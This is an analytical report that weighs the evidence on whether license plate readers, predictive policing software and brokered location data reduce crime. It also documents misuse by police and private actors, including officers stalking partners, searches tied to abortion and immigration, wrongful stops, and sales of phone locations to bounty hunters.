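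In *An evaluation of a major expansion in automated license plate reader*, John Shjarback and James Sarkos linked new cameras in Atlantic City, New Jersey, to fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes, but not to less violent crime overall. The city had started another crime-fighting programme in the same month, and the study had no comparison city, so it is hard to tell how much the cameras contributed.

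Tokson notes that defenders of plate readers now point to a 2026 working paper by Mourtgos and Adams, which is the best evidence so far. Mourtgos and Adams used records from the vendor Flock to find the month in which each of 216 police agencies switched on its first camera. They then compared those agencies' monthly crime figures with those of about 1,800 others serving populations of similar size. In the first year, car theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison group. Other property crime did not fall as much, which suggests that a general drop in crime was not the cause. Flock supplied the data but did not pay for the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026).

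Arrests for car theft rose by about 16%. The absolute gain is small because police cleared only 8.2% of reported car thefts by arrest in 2023. A 16% rise would bring that to about 9.5%, or roughly one more case in every 100. Police did not recover a detectably larger share of stolen cars, but they typically recovered them about six hours sooner.

The rise in arrests began a few months before the cameras were installed. Mourtgos and Adams explain that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft. This also makes the 11% figure harder to interpret, because extra patrols or detectives assigned to car theft would reduce it without affecting other property crime. Some departments may also have bought cameras after an unusually bad year, when thefts would have fallen anyway. Flock reports that the drop was concentrated in the places with the most car theft beforehand,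 which fits this explanation. But some comparison agencies may have had another company's cameras, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. A modest real reduction seems more likely than none, but the paper does not establish how much of the 11% came from the cameras.

Simple before-and-after figures are much weaker evidence, whichever side uses them. Police in Eugene, Oregon, said plate readers had helped them recover stolen cars 30% faster, according to Right Now Oregon's *Eugene police say license plate readers cut stolen car recovery times* (2025). The averages they gave, 15.3 hours against nearly 50 the year before, would mean a cut of about 70%. Critics point to Atlanta, where the share of crimes that police solve has not risen despite more than 28,000 linked cameras, according to the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000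 integrated cameras* (2026). Atlanta's figures alone don't show whether that share would have fallen without the cameras.

### Why a list of solved cases is not an estimate of effect

Much of the public argument for plate readers consists of solved cases. Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, has compiled a database of them. Flock Safety describes a shooting in Rantoul, Illinois, in which police used its data to identify a second suspect in 14 minutes. Such cases are good evidence that the cameras can help, but they don't show how many crimes would have gone unsolved without them.

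A list of cases solved with plate data doesn't show how many additional crimes the cameras helped solve. Suppose a department solves 200 of 1,000 crimes one year, then buys cameras and solves 210 of 1,000 the next, using plate data in 42 of the solved cases. It could truthfully say that cameras helped in 20% of its solved cases, but if nothing else changed, they added only 10. Police would have solved the other 32 anyway, though perhaps more slowly. The list also leaves out searches that led nowhere. It can understate the benefit as well, because it doesn't include thefts that the cameras deterred.

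Flock Safety's best-known statistics come from *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?*, which claimed that the company's products help solve 10% of reported crime in the United States, or 700,000 crimes a year. Flock employees did the study using a customer survey, and two academics oversaw it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said he would have "done things much differently", according to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. He had found police departments' records too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics.

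Flock Safety's newer figure, from *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), is that its technology assisted in 20% of cleared cases where customers use it. The figure is based on 307 agencies' estimates of the share of their own cleared cases in which the technology assisted. Flock used FBI crime data to give larger departments more weight, then extended the result to all its customers. This weighting accounts for differences in department size but can't correct errors in the agencies' estimates.

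In the same survey, about 42% of agencies reported that Flock was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen cars in their area. Mourtgos and Adams, however, found no detectable change in the share of stolen cars recovered. The survey is more recent and the network has grown, which may explain some of the gap. But both findings can be true if police or owners would have found most of those cars without Flock.

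### Forecasting where crime will happen

PredPol's designers ran the most cited trial of predictive policing. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested their earthquake-style model in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. The trial covered 124 days in one division, 152 in another and 234 in the third. Each day the software and a police analyst separately marked 20 squares, 150 metres across, usually for each 12-hour shift, and a random draw decided which map officers would use. Commanders encouraged officers to spend spare time in the squares, and neither commanders nor officers knew whether the software or the analyst had chosen them. The National Science Foundation and military research offices funded the work. Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol and three more sat on its advisory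 board.

The researchers also checked accuracy when officers were not using the maps, in one of the Los Angeles divisions and two areas of Kent, England. The table shows the share of burglaries, vehicle crimes and similar offences that fell inside the marked squares.

| Area | Software | Analyst | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
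| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |

The software was clearly more accurate than the analysts. It is less clear that it reduced crime. The famous result, a 7.4% reduction, comes from fitting a straight line to each day's crime count and patrol time:

crimes per day = crimes with no patrol − b × minutes spent in the squares

On days with the software's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime (b = 0.00098). At average patrol times, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4% below the estimated 58 with no patrols in the squares. CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, wrongly presents the 7.4% as a comparison with patrols guided by analysts.

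On days with the analyst's map, b was 0.00047, which was not statistically different from zero. This doesn't establish that the software did better, because the difference between the two results could easily be chance. That difference is 0.00051, with a standard error of about 0.00067, calculated from the published figures.

The raw counts also show little difference. Foothill division had 346 target crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood had 8.7 a day with the software and 8.9 with the analyst. (The published totals for Southwest leave out some analyst shifts, so they aren't comparable.)

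Using patrol time is also a problem because officers visited the squares when they were free, and a day with many burglaries gives them more calls to answer and less free time. The line could therefore slope downwards even if the patrols prevented nothing.

In 2012, Shreveport, Louisiana, compared crime forecasts with ordinary crime maps. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated the trial for RAND, a non-profit research organisation, in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, paid for it. Three randomly chosen districts received maps of blocks where a statistical model predicted property crime, and three similar districts received maps of recent crimes. Officers in both groups worked overtime on property crime.

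RAND's trial of predictive policing found no statistically significant difference in crime between districts that used forecasts and comparison districts. The trial could have missed a real effect, since it had only six districts and their monthly crime counts were low and erratic. Police also never held the planned monthly meetings meant to keep tactics consistent, and the hours they put in fell by more than 60% over the trial. In the first four months, property crime in two of the forecast districts fell 35% relative to their comparison districts, but the improvement did not last. Those two districts had used dedicated patrols and a supervisor, so the drop may have been due more to their tactics than to the forecasts. The forecast districts spent 6% to 10% less than the comparison districts.

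Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues ran a larger trial across 20 Philadelphia districts. The *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (2021) compared three ways of using forecasts with normal policing. When a marked car patrolled the predicted squares, property crime in and around them fell by 31%, but the numbers were too small for the result to be statistically significant. Using unmarked cars or telling officers about the squares had no clear benefit, and none of the three approaches reduced violent crime.

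The 31% reduction amounted to about three fewer crimes per district over three months. With one car on duty for eight hours a day, that is around 240 hours of patrol for each crime prevented. No district in the trial had a marked car patrolling squares chosen in some other way, so any benefit might have come from the car rather than the forecast.

### What a low hit rate means

*How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (The Markup, 2023) tested PredPol's predictions in Plainfield, New Jersey, where police had bought the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. This made accuracy easier to judge, because when officers follow a prediction and no crime is reported, the prediction may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred the crime. The analysis covers 23,631 predictions, made over ten months in 2018, for places no patrol visited. Only 0.6% of robbery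 and assault predictions and 0.1% of burglary predictions matched a reported crime of that type at the predicted place and time.

Those numbers make the software look worse than it was, because it made about 80 predictions a day in a city with only about one relevant crime a day. Even if each of the 336 reported crimes had matched one prediction, the hit rate would have been only 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup judged this slightly better than picking locations at random. The software still did poorly on burglary, predicting eight of 116.

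Even if PredPol's predictions had been highly accurate, they might not have reduced crime. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, which stopped using the software, wrote that many officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. If so, a correct forecast would have sent them where they would have gone anyway. The company, by then renamed Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023.

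### Scoring people and buying location data

RAND also evaluated an early version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List. Its 2016 study found that people on the list were no less likely to become victims of gun violence than similar people who were not on it, but police were more likely to arrest them. The list may have correctly identified people who went on to shoot someone, or detectives may have used it as a source of suspects. The arrest figures can't distinguish between these explanations. The finding that people on the list were no safer from gun violence is clearer evidence against the programme, since protecting people was one of its aims. It doesn't show that the scores were inaccurate, because even accurate forecasts don't prevent crime if police have no effective response to them.

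The public evidence on location data that police buy from brokers consists mostly of individual cases, such as the Tucson burglaries. The Tucson case shows that a search can produce a useful lead, but not how often searches do so, or whether police could have found the same suspect with a warrant. The data may still be useful, but without published evaluations nobody can support a claim about how much crime it solves or prevents. Agencies could answer part of the question from their own records, by counting their searches and recording which ones led to the right person.

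### What an adequate trial would measure

A good trial of plate readers would start with many cities that had already decided to buy them and randomly choose which got them first. Random timing would help researchers avoid crediting the readers with the effects of a crackdown on car theft that began at the same time. The cities still waiting could spend the same amount on detectives or ordinary cameras, so that researchers could tell whether plate readers were the better purchase.

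The trial should also vary how long police keep the records. None of the studies so far separates the value of instant alerts from that of a searchable archive. If cities that deleted records after a day cut car theft as much as cities that kept them for a month, keeping the archive would need another justification, such as solving murders.

To measure whether these tools reduce crime, researchers would need to count crimes in neighbouring areas too, in case thieves moved there. They would need to survey residents as well as read police files, since only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police, according to a 2019 federal report cited by The Markup. Arrests should count as a benefit only if they prove justified, because wrongful arrests also raise the total.

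Evaluations of these tools should also count wrongful stops. According to the Reason Foundation, the Institute for Justice counted at least 31 innocent drivers whom police stopped after plate-reader errors, only about a third of which were camera misreads. Like a list of solved cases, the count includes only incidents that became known, so it can't show how often such stops happen. Police in a trial would have to record every stop that followed an alert, how long it lasted, whether officers drew their guns, and whether the driver had done anything wrong. In a trial of crime forecasts, they would also have to record searches in predicted areas that found nothing.

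If a city with 1,000 car thefts a year knew that cameras prevented 110 of them and led police to hold 15 innocent people at gunpoint, its council could debate whether the cameras were worth it. At present, the council would have a rough estimate of the thefts prevented and no estimate of how many innocent people were held.

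## How have police misused these systems?

Most of the misuse that has come to light consists of police staff looking up people they know on plate readers. The longest public list is the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which had 279 entries by the autumn of 2026. The institute, which is suing Norfolk and San Jose over their cameras, collects cases from news reports and public records. It leaves out cameras on patrol cars and covers only fixed ones that are always on. Counting the entries in each of its four categories gives these totals:

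| Category | What it covers | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Non-law-enforcement use | Searches for personal or unspecified reasons | 131 |
| Stalking | Tracking a partner, a romantic rival or a relative | 82 |
| Error | Misread plates and officers' misinterpretations | 36 |
| Other misuse | Broken policies, unauthorised sharing and the rest | 28 |

Two more entries have no category. Each entry is a sentence or two long. Some describe convictions and others describe an unnamed officer on leave, so the total may include false accusations.

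### Officers who followed people they knew

In late 2023 Marci Bakely, of Jefferson, Georgia, broke up with Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, a small town nearby. He kept texting her about where she had been, sometimes within minutes of her being there. She put cameras around her home and asked a mechanic three times to check her car for trackers. In July 2024 he texted her that he had used a "Flock camera" and promised never to look again.

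She later found her plate on HaveIBeenFlocked, a website that collects the search logs police have released. According to the site, Steffman had looked up her car and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. The Washington Post reconstructed the case in an investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer also published as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026).

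In August 2025 Bakely asked a judge for a restraining order. The judge called Steffman's conduct "concerning" but refused because Bakely had no evidence that the stalking was still going on. State agents arrested Steffman that November on charges of stalking, harassment and misusing plate readers. As chief, he had run the department that should have been checking his searches. He died in April 2026, before a trial, so no court ruled on the charges.

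The Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with misusing plate readers or accused of it. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer was spying on a partner, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman the officer wanted to meet. The cases have ended very differently:

| Outcome | Officer | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Jury conviction, six years in prison | California deputy | Stalked his former fiancée and gained unauthorised access to electronic data |
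| Guilty plea, 18 months' probation | Kansas police lieutenant | Used Flock to track his estranged wife |
| No-contest plea, probation | Florida officer | Ran 192 improper searches, according to internal investigators |
| Charged, pleaded not guilty | Wisconsin officer | Allegedly checked whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic |
| Indicted on 100 felony counts | Texas officer | Allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew |
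| No charges | Idaho sheriff | Searched for his wife's car hundreds of times, and said he was testing the system |

Idaho's attorney general said that misusing a plate reader is not a crime in itself there.

Some officers have allegedly run searches for other people. The Institute for Justice lists a San Jose officer who lost his job after allegedly tracking a domestic violence victim for her abuser. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police arrested an officer accused of looking up an undercover investigator's car for a drug suspect.

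Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, told the Post that the company can't change human nature but can make sure people who misuse its product face consequences. The company has some evidence for this. It said police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after a new Flock feature flagged suspicious searches. But in at least ten entries on the Institute for Justice's list, the department acted only after journalists asked questions or found the pattern themselves. In Milwaukee, an officer's alleged searches came to light when the people he was tracking looked up their own plates, according to the institute's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. Prosecutors later also charged the detective assigned to investigate him with misconduct over Flock searches.

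### A man who had sued the sheriff

Tyler Murkerson sued the sheriff of Coweta County, Georgia, in September 2024. He said deputies had forced him to the ground, used a Taser on him and arrested him in a gas station parking lot over a seat-belt law that did not apply there. A court had already dismissed every charge against him. In October 2026 he filed a second suit, alleging that sheriff's staff had searched for his car on Flock while the first suit was pending.

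*Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the log lists five searches between May 4 and November 18, 2025, each covering more than 6,000 agencies' cameras. Murkerson knows the stated reasons for only two, "info" and "37". His complaint alleges that the employee who typed "37" did so for most of his thousands of searches and gave a case number for only four. Murkerson also says that deputies parked near his home and in his business's lot.

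No court has ruled on any of this. The log is good evidence that someone searched for Murkerson's car but weak evidence of why. Five searches in 197 days would not have let anyone follow his daily movements, and an employee who typed "37" for nearly every search presumably typed it for legitimate ones too. The county could best respond by naming an investigation that involved the car. Georgia allows police to use plate data only for an investigation or other police activity, so without either, the searches may have been illegal whatever the motive. Three Coweta employees resigned in August 2026 during an audit of their Flock use, according to the Institute for Justice, but no public evidence links them to Murkerson.

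The institute lists two similar cases with stronger evidence in the logs. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, several deputies ran more than 100 searches for the car of a man who had filed a complaint against one of them. He alleges retaliation. In Akron, Ohio, an officer and an analyst tracked a prominent police critic and entered "activist recording" as the reason, which broke department policy.

### What the logs can and cannot show

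Flock logs who ran each search, when, for which plate, across how many agencies' cameras, and the reason the officer typed. An agency can also see searches that other agencies run on its cameras, so a small town may have records of searches by police across the country. Suncoast Searchlight's *How we analyzed the Flock license plate reader data* (2025) analyzed records of more than 4 million searches that researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois.

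The reasons officers enter for searches are often useless. In Norfolk, "cj", "stolen" and "inv" were the reasons given for nearly a third of 230,000 searches, and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, found that 85% of local police searches had a one-word reason and less than 3% had a link to a criminal case. Torpey reports that someone at a sheriff's office in Indiana searched more than 19,000 cameras with the reason "LMAO".

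A vague search reason doesn't prove misuse, since an honest officer may just be in a hurry, and a more specific reason may be false. WRGA's *Ex-Indiana deputy charged with felony for allegedly using Flock cameras* (2026) describes a former deputy who allegedly searched for his girlfriend's plate more than 2,000 times and recorded the searches as city planning work. To catch a false reason, someone has to compare it with the officer's actual work.

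Repeated searches are much easier to spot in the logs. Hundreds of searches for one woman's car, many in the middle of the night, need an explanation whatever reason the officer typed. Flock's audit feature, introduced in April 2026, checks for patterns such as repeated queries for the same vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. But an officer who checks once where his ex-wife went on Saturday night, and types "stolen" as the reason, leaves an entry that looks like thousands of honest ones. This may be why the known cases so often involve hundreds or thousands of searches.

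The logs also take a long time to read. RANGE Media, a local news outlet, counted 2,301,239 searches of cameras in Spokane County, Washington, in under six months. That is about 13,000 a day, and reading one day's entries at ten seconds each would take about 37 hours.

In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026) promised that Flock would require a case code for every police search by the end of 2026 and flag emergency exceptions for review. EFF correctly objects that an officer can reuse a genuine case number, but a supervisor can at least open that case file and look for the plate, which is impossible when the only reason given is "investigation." Jay Stanley of the ACLU told the Post that case numbers would make lying harder in departments that care enough to look.

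Outsiders may find it harder to check for misuse. Van Pelt writes in *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, published by HaveIBeenFlocked, that Flock moved to remove users' names from the logs after audit tools helped bring charges against two Georgia officers. Without some other label for each user, a reader of the logs could not tell whether one officer searched for a plate 300 times or 300 officers each searched once.

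### Why the list gives no rate

David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, told the Post that the 40 or so known Flock cases were "an infinitesimally small number" and "truly a nonissue". The Institute for Justice lists 213 entries in its two categories of personal misuse, nearly all involving Flock, or about one for every 660 of Flock's 140,000 active users.

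That would be the rate only if every offender had been caught. The true rate depends on how many go unnoticed:

share of users who misuse the system ≈ known cases ÷ (share of cases discovered × users)

About one user in 66 has misused the system if police, victims and reporters discover one case in ten, and about one in seven has if they discover one in 100. Nobody knows which discovery rate is closer to the truth, and both estimates are rough because the cases go back several years and the users have changed in that time.

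The number of known cases depends heavily on who is looking for them. By late August 2026, 57 of the 170 entries on the Institute for Justice's list came from Georgia, which has about 3% of the US population, according to Jarrett (2026), in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*. Georgia has made misuse of plate data a specific crime, and many of its agencies have been auditing their staff. The list had just over 140 entries when it opened on August 12, according to the institute's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). By the autumn it had nearly twice as many, but much of the newly listed misuse had happened months or years earlier.

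The entries also differ in size. One covers an officer who looked up a relative's car, another covers more than 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's data by out-of-state agencies, and a third covers about 1,000 misreads in Roseville.

A count of searches would help but would not be enough to estimate the rate of misuse. A department could do that by picking some users at random and checking every plate they had searched against the cars of their relatives, former partners and colleagues. This would also find officers who had searched only once or twice.

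### The Texas abortion search

Sometimes an agency itself misuses the system by searching for a purpose that the public, or the town that owns the cameras, never agreed to. The best-documented example began on May 9, 2025, when a man in Johnson County, Texas, told the sheriff's office that his partner had ended her pregnancy with pills about two weeks earlier.

About two and a half hours after his call, a sergeant searched for the woman's car on Flock and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The sergeant first searched a week of records from 17,684 cameras, then a month of records from 83,345. Some of the cameras were in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

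404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* broke the story later that month. Sheriff Adam King said the woman's family was afraid she would bleed to death, and that deputies were trying to get her to a hospital. Flock said police were looking for her as a missing person and never had her under criminal investigation.

Records that EFF obtained contradict much of this. The lead detective's sworn affidavit describes a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". Deputies collected photographs and packaging that the man had kept, asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge the woman, and learned that Texas law did not allow it. The investigation stayed open for more than a month. The detective did not mention worried relatives or any blood.

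The sergeant gave his account in a report dated June 5, after the search had become national news. He wrote that officers at the house had told him about a large amount of blood, and that he feared the man had hurt the woman and her children. He did not explain why he had typed "had an abortion".

The sheriff's fear for the woman may have been real. A week after the search, she went to his office and reported that the man had choked her and held a gun to her head shortly after the abortion. Prosecutors later charged him in connection with the assault. One officer could have been worried about her while another was building a case against her. But the sheriff's claim that she was never under investigation is hard to reconcile with his own office's records, and she had taken the pills about two weeks before the search.

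The agencies whose cameras the sergeant searched could have seen the word "abortion" in their logs. A spokesman for the sheriff's office in Spokane County, Washington, told RANGE Media that the office noticed it only after 404 Media's report.

### Searches for immigration officers and of protesters

Cities that had promised not to help with immigration enforcement found that outsiders were using their cameras for it. The Institute for Justice lists Dayton, Ohio, where more than 140 agencies from around the country ran immigration-related searches over several years, against city policy. Police in nearby Kettering had made the same promise, but 184 such searches included the city's cameras in January 2026. In Richmond, Virginia, the system's administrator gave a login to an analyst at the federal firearms bureau, who ran immigration searches that department policy did not allow.

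Flock's statements made this harder for cities to see. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) acknowledged that the company had run limited pilots with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and that some of its public statements had been inaccurate. He said the pilots were meant to help fight human trafficking, among other things. Flock says it has since paused the Border Patrol's access, but according to EFF, federal immigration officers have still obtained data from local police who searched for them or lent them logins.

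EFF also analysed more than 12 million searches that 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025, and found that more than 50 agencies had together run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38 of them. In Tempe, Arizona, officers looking for a vehicle after the "No Kings" protests of June 2025 apparently searched for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period.

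The hundreds of protest-related searches that EFF found are a tiny share of the 12 million, and some had an obvious justification. Police in Wichita, Kansas, for example, ran 22 searches after a tip that someone planned to harm people at protests. The true number of protest-related searches must be higher, because EFF could find only those in which the officer mentioned the protest, and officers gave vague reasons such as "investigation" for about 20% of all searches. Even when an officer did mention a protest, that word alone doesn't show whether police were looking for a marcher or for someone who had attacked one.

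### Innocent drivers stopped or jailed

In April 2024, police in Toledo, Ohio, stopped Brandon Upchurch at gunpoint because a Flock camera had wrongly matched his truck to a stolen vehicle, according to the AI Incident Database's *Automated license plate readers (ALPR)*. The camera had read a 7 on his plate as a 2. According to the Institute for Justice, officers set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours.

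Officers drew their guns in 17 of the institute's 36 error entries. Misreads caused many of those stops, and hot-list mistakes caused others. Police in Española, New Mexico, held innocent people at gunpoint twice in July 2023. In one case a camera had misread two sisters' plate, and in the other officers had stopped a teenager after entering the wrong information.

In the four longest detentions on the list, police in Atlanta, San Diego and two Florida counties wrongly linked a driver's car to an earlier crime or police chase. The drivers spent between 12 days and a month in jail. An officer can check a stolen-car alert by reading the plate. That quick check doesn't work when a camera has photographed a car near a crime, because the plate may be right and the driver still innocent. A driver in Reidsville, North Carolina, who says police accused him of reckless driving based on a Flock photograph,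 cleared himself with a Wendy's receipt that placed him somewhere else.

Langley claims that Flock's safeguards result in fewer than nine "human-reported" errors per million alerts. In Roseville, 71% of alerts were misreads, or about 710,000 per million. Older cameras may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably exists because Flock's figure counts only the errors people report. A dispatcher who ignores a wrong alert has no particular reason to tell Flock.

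### Borrowed logins and unclaimed cameras

Flock did not require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for everyone until August 2026. Before then, a borrowed or stolen password was enough to get into any account without this protection.

An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, according to the Institute for Justice, so the searches would have been logged under the wrong name. A detective in Louisville, Kentucky, shared his login with a federal drug agent, against city policy. Accounts can also stay open when they should not. An officer in Akron kept searching Flock while on leave after fatally shooting a 15-year-old boy, and again while suspended over sexual assault allegations.

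Other failures involved whole agencies or the cameras themselves. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's data, and officials covered the cameras. Officials in Millcreek, Utah, removed a Flock camera from city property after failing to find out who had installed it or who could see its data. A Florida county found 14 cameras that nobody had authorised, according to TechSpot's *Flock faces lawsuit after deputies allegedly used its cameras to retaliate* (2026). In October 2026, 11 of them were still unclaimed.

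## How have private actors misused brokered data?

Bounty hunters have bought the live locations of people's phones, and an anti-abortion group has used location data to advertise to visitors to Planned Parenthood clinics. Much less is known about private misuse than about police misuse. Flock's search logs exposed many of the officers who misused its license-plate readers, but when a private company buys someone's location, that person usually has no log to check. Most of the known cases came to light through journalists, a senator's staff or a criminal investigation.

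### Bounty hunters and the phone carriers

Until 2019, Sprint and T-Mobile sold their customers' locations to two wholesalers, LocationSmart and Zumigo. The wholesalers resold access, sometimes through another middleman, to companies offering services such as roadside assistance. The carriers had no contracts with those companies and relied on the wholesalers to make sure customers had consented. Neither carrier disputed these facts, according to the appeals court opinion that upheld $92 million in fines against them, *Sprint Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission and United States of America* (Pan, 2025).

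T-Mobile reviewed how each company planned to use its customers' location data and gave every approved use an ID number, which the company had to send with each request. It approved LocateUrCell to help people find lost phones. In 2017, T-Mobile learned that LocateUrCell was also supplying locations to bail-bond companies, which post bail for defendants and can lose the money if the defendants don't come to court. LocateUrCell sent the same ID number with both kinds of request, so T-Mobile couldn't tell them apart.

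The prison phone company Securus had approval to check that people receiving inmates' calls were not near the prison. It also let police locate phones without their owners' consent. Officers had to upload a warrant or similar document, but Securus gave them the location immediately, whatever the document was. Cory Hutcheson, a deputy sheriff in Missouri, tracked hundreds of people, including a judge and other officers, by uploading irrelevant papers such as his health insurance policy, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Brief for Respondents* (2025) in the same case.

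Eight months after The New York Times exposed Securus in May 2018, the journalist Joseph Cox paid a bounty hunter $300 to locate a phone, and the bounty hunter found it. The location had come through MicroBilt, a company that bought access to phone location data from Zumigo and sold it to landlords, car dealers and the bail industry. T-Mobile had approved MicroBilt without knowing that it passed the data on, and Sprint did not know that MicroBilt had its customers' data.

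T-Mobile closed its programme in February 2019, nine months after the Securus story, and Sprint followed in May. T-Mobile's $80 million fine equalled about nine hours of its 2023 revenue. The FCC fined Verizon $46.9 million over similar sales. Verizon asked the Supreme Court to revisit the case, and the court refused in August 2026, according to *Supreme Court rejects Verizon effort to get $46.9M FCC fine refund* (Betz, 2026).

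### Advertisements for clinic visitors

The Veritas Society, a non-profit set up by Wisconsin Right to Life, hired the advertising agency Recrue Media, which bought location data from the broker Near Intelligence, as Beck explains for EFF. The agency drew boundaries around clinics on a map. People who had been inside those boundaries then saw advertisements suggesting that they could "save" their pregnancies, according to Healthcare Dive. The campaign used data on visits to nearly 600 Planned Parenthood locations, and EPIC's *Data Broker Helped Anti-Abortion Group Target Planned Parenthood Visitors, Wyden Letter Reveals* (2024) describes it as apparently the largest publicly known campaign of its kind.

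Advertisers can target phones by location without learning anyone's name. A car dealer could use this method to reach people who had visited a rival's showroom. But a boundary around a clinic includes staff, companions and patients who came for contraception, as well as women considering an abortion. A partner or parent who sees an advertisement about abortion on someone's phone might also wonder where its owner has been. Near's chief privacy officer told the staff of Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, that the company had no technical controls to stop customers from targeting visitors to sensitive places.

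The Wall Street Journal reported the campaign in May 2023. Near later filed for bankruptcy, which created a new risk because a bankrupt company can sell its data to pay its debts. In February 2024, Wyden urged the FTC to make sure that Near's location data on Americans was destroyed. The Markup (2024) reported a precedent from 2010, when the FTC stepped into the bankruptcy of XY, a magazine for young gay men, to block the use of 11 years of subscribers' personal data.

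### A gunman's list of websites

On June 14, 2025, a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota state representative, and her husband, and wounded a state senator and his wife. Federal prosecutors charged Vance Boelter. In his car, police found notebooks with the names of more than 45 officials and a list of 11 data brokers, with notes on which were free and how much information each needed for a search, according to The Record's *Minnesota lawmaker's alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (2025).

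Gizmodo reported that Boelter had got his victims' addresses from data brokers, but the list does not show that. Newstalk ZB pointed out that nobody had proved he used the sites. Hortman had published her home address on her campaign website, and Boelter had allegedly written that "most property records in America are public".

The list is good evidence that someone planning to kill officials saw people-search sites as useful, but it does little to show that closing the sites would have saved anyone. The sites would matter more to an attacker whose targets rent their homes or keep their addresses private, because property records don't name tenants. They also save time by putting addresses, phone numbers and relatives in one place, while looking up 45 people in county records and on campaign websites could take days.

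### Tracking American troops

A foreign government can buy from the same market, directly or through a company that hides its involvement. In a letter of April 14, 2026, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data "to target or surveil" its personnel. Satter (2026), in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*, reported for Reuters that the letter gave no further details. The letter did not name a buyer or seller, or connect the data to any attack. Wyden and other lawmakers called the letter the first official confirmation that adversaries had targeted American forces this way in an active war zone.

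The evidence that such tracking is possible is stronger. In 2016, an American defence contractor used commercial data to follow special operations troops from their bases in the United States to a staging post in Syria. More recently, Wired and two German news organisations used billions of coordinates from a broker to trace people's movements at or around 11 American military and intelligence sites in Germany. A hostile buyer could have done the same with the same data.

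By September 2026 the Air Force and the Army had turned off advertising identifiers on their phones, according to The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices* (2026). Zach Edwards of the advertising-privacy company Decryptads welcomed the change but warned that other technical details could still expose soldiers. The change also doesn't affect soldiers' personal phones. In July, Reuters reported that commanders might order some troops in the Middle East to hand over their phones, mainly out of concern about videos the troops were posting online.

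### Plate readers in private hands

Businesses and homeowners' associations also run plate readers, and police can search many of them, as Norfolk's police do with the cameras at Home Depot and Lowe's. If a city council votes to remove its own cameras, those at a shopping centre remain, and police elsewhere may still be able to search them.

Repossession agents collect plate records with cameras mounted on their own cars. They drive through streets and car parks, looking for vehicles whose owners have stopped paying their loans. Like police systems that use hot lists, the software looks for a few wanted plates but also stores the rest. Digital Recognition Network, which belongs to Motorola Solutions, pools these records and sells searches to lenders, insurers and private investigators. Police who use Motorola's plate-reader software can also get access to the pool.

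Repossession agents' cameras produce fewer records than a network of fixed cameras, but each record can reveal more because the agents photograph parked cars. One picture taken on a residential street at 3 a.m. may be enough to show where the driver lives, while a fixed camera usually can't show where a car stops.

Little is known about how often private operators misuse their cameras. A member of a homeowners' association with a login could check when a neighbour comes and goes, or who visits. Outsiders obtained many of the police search logs through public-records requests, which private companies and associations generally don't have to answer, so the shortage of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

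### Why victims rarely get redress

Victims often don't know that anyone has bought their data. Even Sprint didn't know that MicroBilt had its customers' locations, so the customers had little chance of finding out.

A customer who suspects a sale has to trace it through several companies. According to the FCC, the carriers could not make Securus cooperate when they looked into the abuses, and Zumigo ignored Sprint's request for information about MicroBilt. Sprint could threaten to cut off Zumigo's supply of location data, which a customer cannot do.

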